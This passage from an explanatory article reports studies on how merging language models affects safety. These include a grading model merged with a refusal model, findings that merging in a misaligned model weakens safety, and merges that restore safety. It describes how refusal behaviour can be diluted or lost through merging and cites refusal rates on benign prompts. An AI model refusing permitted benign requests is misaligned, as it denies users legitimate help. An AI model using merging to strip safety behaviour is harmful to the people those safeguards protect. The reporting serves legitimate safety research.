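The two sets of changes hardly conflicted in direction, but the changes for refusal were four to five times as large. Choudhary and colleagues see this difference in size as the main cause. It explains the TIES result well, because TIES is designed to favour large changes, but it explains the plain average less well, because averaging halves both sets of changes whatever their size. When the researchers retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, its large changes became much rarer, but the plain average still graded only 10.5% of prompts correctly.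 With the retrained model, DARE-TIES graded 20.0% correctly, while its refusal rate fell to 29.2%. Merging the grading model with the original model would show how much damage halving alone does.

The study covers one small model, one pair of skills and equal weights, so larger models may behave differently. Choudhary and colleagues also cite a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, which found that merging a misaligned model with aligned ones can make the merged model less safe.

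Merging can also restore safety that specialist training removed. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, combined the changes that make a model an expert in some field with the changes that make it safe. The merged model was safer than the expert model and kept its usefulness. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other merging methods that reverse safety losses. It also describes subtracting the changes that produce an unwanted behaviour, which requires first training a model that shows the behaviour.

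Some developers merge a model with the version from before it learned to follow instructions, so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested how this affects safety in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B. As the share of the earlier version grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about that version's level, between 43% and 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge barely changed.

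The paper argues that such a merge is always at least as safe as the earlier version. Its measurements are broadly consistent with this, but averaging parameters does not guarantee that the merged model's behavior will fall between that of the two original models. In Choudhary and colleagues' experiment, the DARE-TIES merge answered 72.9% of benign prompts, slightly fewer than either original model.
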